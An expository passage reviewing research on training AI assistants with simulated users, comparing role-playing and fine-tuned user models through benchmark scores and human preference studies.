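An assistant might learn something useful even from an unrealistically polite simulated user, so a misleading score doesn't prove that training on simulated users is harmful. Suh and colleagues tested the effect of training directly by training copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and keeping everything else the same. One simulated user was a language model instructed to act as a user. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

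The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one, and continued the conversation from there for at least five turns.

The assistant trained with the role-playing model as its user improved from 68.5 to 88.5 points out of 100 when tested with that same model. But people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 46.5 to 54.9. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned model to the untrained one 58.1 percent of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing model 57.3 percent of the time. The same graders scored both trained assistants during training, so flaws in the grading alone can't explain the difference.

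Most or all of the benefit of training therefore disappeared when the simulated user was unrealistic. The study doesn't show that such training made the assistant worse than no training. The assistant had only 3 billion parameters, and people tested it only on writing, so larger assistants or other tasks might give different results.

The researchers also tested each assistant with the simulated users it had not trained on. The table shows the average grades for two of these test users. The third and fourth assistants trained with role-playing models that had more realistic features.

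| Assistant's training | Tested with basic role-player | Tested with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-player with varied personas | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 |

If we treat the fine-tuned user as the true partner, the modeling gain is 82.5 − 60.9 = 21.6 points. The assistant trained on the basic role-player has a mismatch loss of 9.6 points, or 44 percent of the gain. Training with varied personas reduces the loss to 2.2 points, or about 10 percent. The assistant trained on the basic role-player ranks second when tested with that role-player, but last among the trained assistants when tested with the fine-tuned user.

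The mismatch did more damage in longer conversations. The fine-tuned user's later messages were harder to handle, and grades fell faster for an assistant trained on a role-player than for the one trained on the fine-tuned user. This fits the earlier proofs about errors that accumulate over time.

The benefit also depended on the type of task. On creative writing tasks in WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained on the basic role-player. The difference was not statistically significant for math and coding. Those tasks usually have a correct answer, so success probably depends less on how the assistant deals with the user.

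### Training gains that carried over

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) also trained an assistant on a simulated user, played by GPT-4o mini, and people did prefer the result. To judge a possible reply, the researchers had the simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation for a few turns, then scored the whole exchange. The score rewarded success at the task and engagement with the user, and penalized length. A clarifying question could therefore score higher than an immediate answer based on a guess.

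In a study with 201 people, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 percent compared with the original model. When the original model was only instructed to ask questions, it often asked unnecessary ones, and people finished 15.6 percent faster with the trained assistant than with this version. Some participants still complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given.

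Participants in this study and in Suh and colleagues' did the same three kinds of writing, so the different results are surprising. The studies used different assistants, rewards, simulated users and ways of collecting ratings, and neither isolates the reason. One possible explanation is that Wu and colleagues mainly taught their assistant to ask before making assumptions. This helps almost anyone who makes a vague request, so it may not matter much whether the simulated user phrases things as a person would. They also didn't train an assistant on a more realistic simulated user, so a better partner model might have produced a larger gain.

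*Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) reports a smaller test, with a robot that asks its user which object they mean. The trained robot completed 29 of 50 tasks with a simulated user and 27 with a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The person's answers averaged 4.3 words, compared with 30.2 for the simulated user. The extra failures mostly happened when a short answer didn't distinguish the right object from similar ones nearby. Training on long answers did little harm here, probably because a few words are usually enough to identify an object.

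### More realistic simulated users

Fine-tuning the simulated user on real conversations has the best evidence of the remedies, because it is the only one Suh and colleagues tested with people, and they found that it helped. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the untrained one 55.4 percent of the time. Starting conversations with real opening messages raised this to 59.9 percent, and adding varied personas to the role-player's instructions raised it to 61.3 percent. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user reached 68.4 percent, although this comparison may favor it because WildBench comes from the same collection of conversations as the fine-tuning data.

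Making the simulated user a larger model improved the assistant only when the simulated user was fine-tuned. When the fine-tuned model grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one rose from 67.9 to 75.0 percent. Larger models that only role-played users produced no significant improvement, perhaps because they wrote more fluently without behaving more like people.

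Instructions meant to make a simulated user more realistic can also make it less accurate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used their findings to write a new persona for GPT-5 mini and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The average error in the agent's success rate rose from 18 to 29 percentage points.

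A simulated user can be more difficult without being more realistic. When Naous and colleagues replaced a GPT-4o user with UserLM-8b, a model they trained on real conversations, a GPT-4o assistant's score on math and coding problems fell from 74.6 to 57.4 percent. They interpret the lower score as more realistic, but no people attempted those problems with the assistant. On τ-bench, Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored UserLM-8b's similarity to human users at 62.0, compared with 76.0 for the best simulated user and 92.7 for people compared with each other. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent instead of playing the customer. Training on open-ended chats may not prepare a model to follow detailed instructions for playing a customer.

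Phan and colleagues trained a simulated user on real conversations and on 13 difficult behaviors, such as adding requirements along the way or refusing to clarify a request. They then trained one agent with this simulated user and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, and tested both with nine other simulated users. The first agent scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 points to the other's 26.1. Training with varied partners had similar benefits in the cooking games, but these language-model agents have not been tested with people.

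Even a simulated user fitted to real conversations can go out of date, because people respond differently to different assistants. The WildChat users in the study by Suh and colleagues were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. To check whether this mattered, the researchers fine-tuned a second simulated user on conversations with other assistants from a different period. The assistant trained with the first fine-tuned user still did best with the second, scoring 82.8 points to the runner-up's 76.8. The assistant's behavior also changes during training, which may lead to conversations unlike any in the recordings, but the researchers didn't test this.
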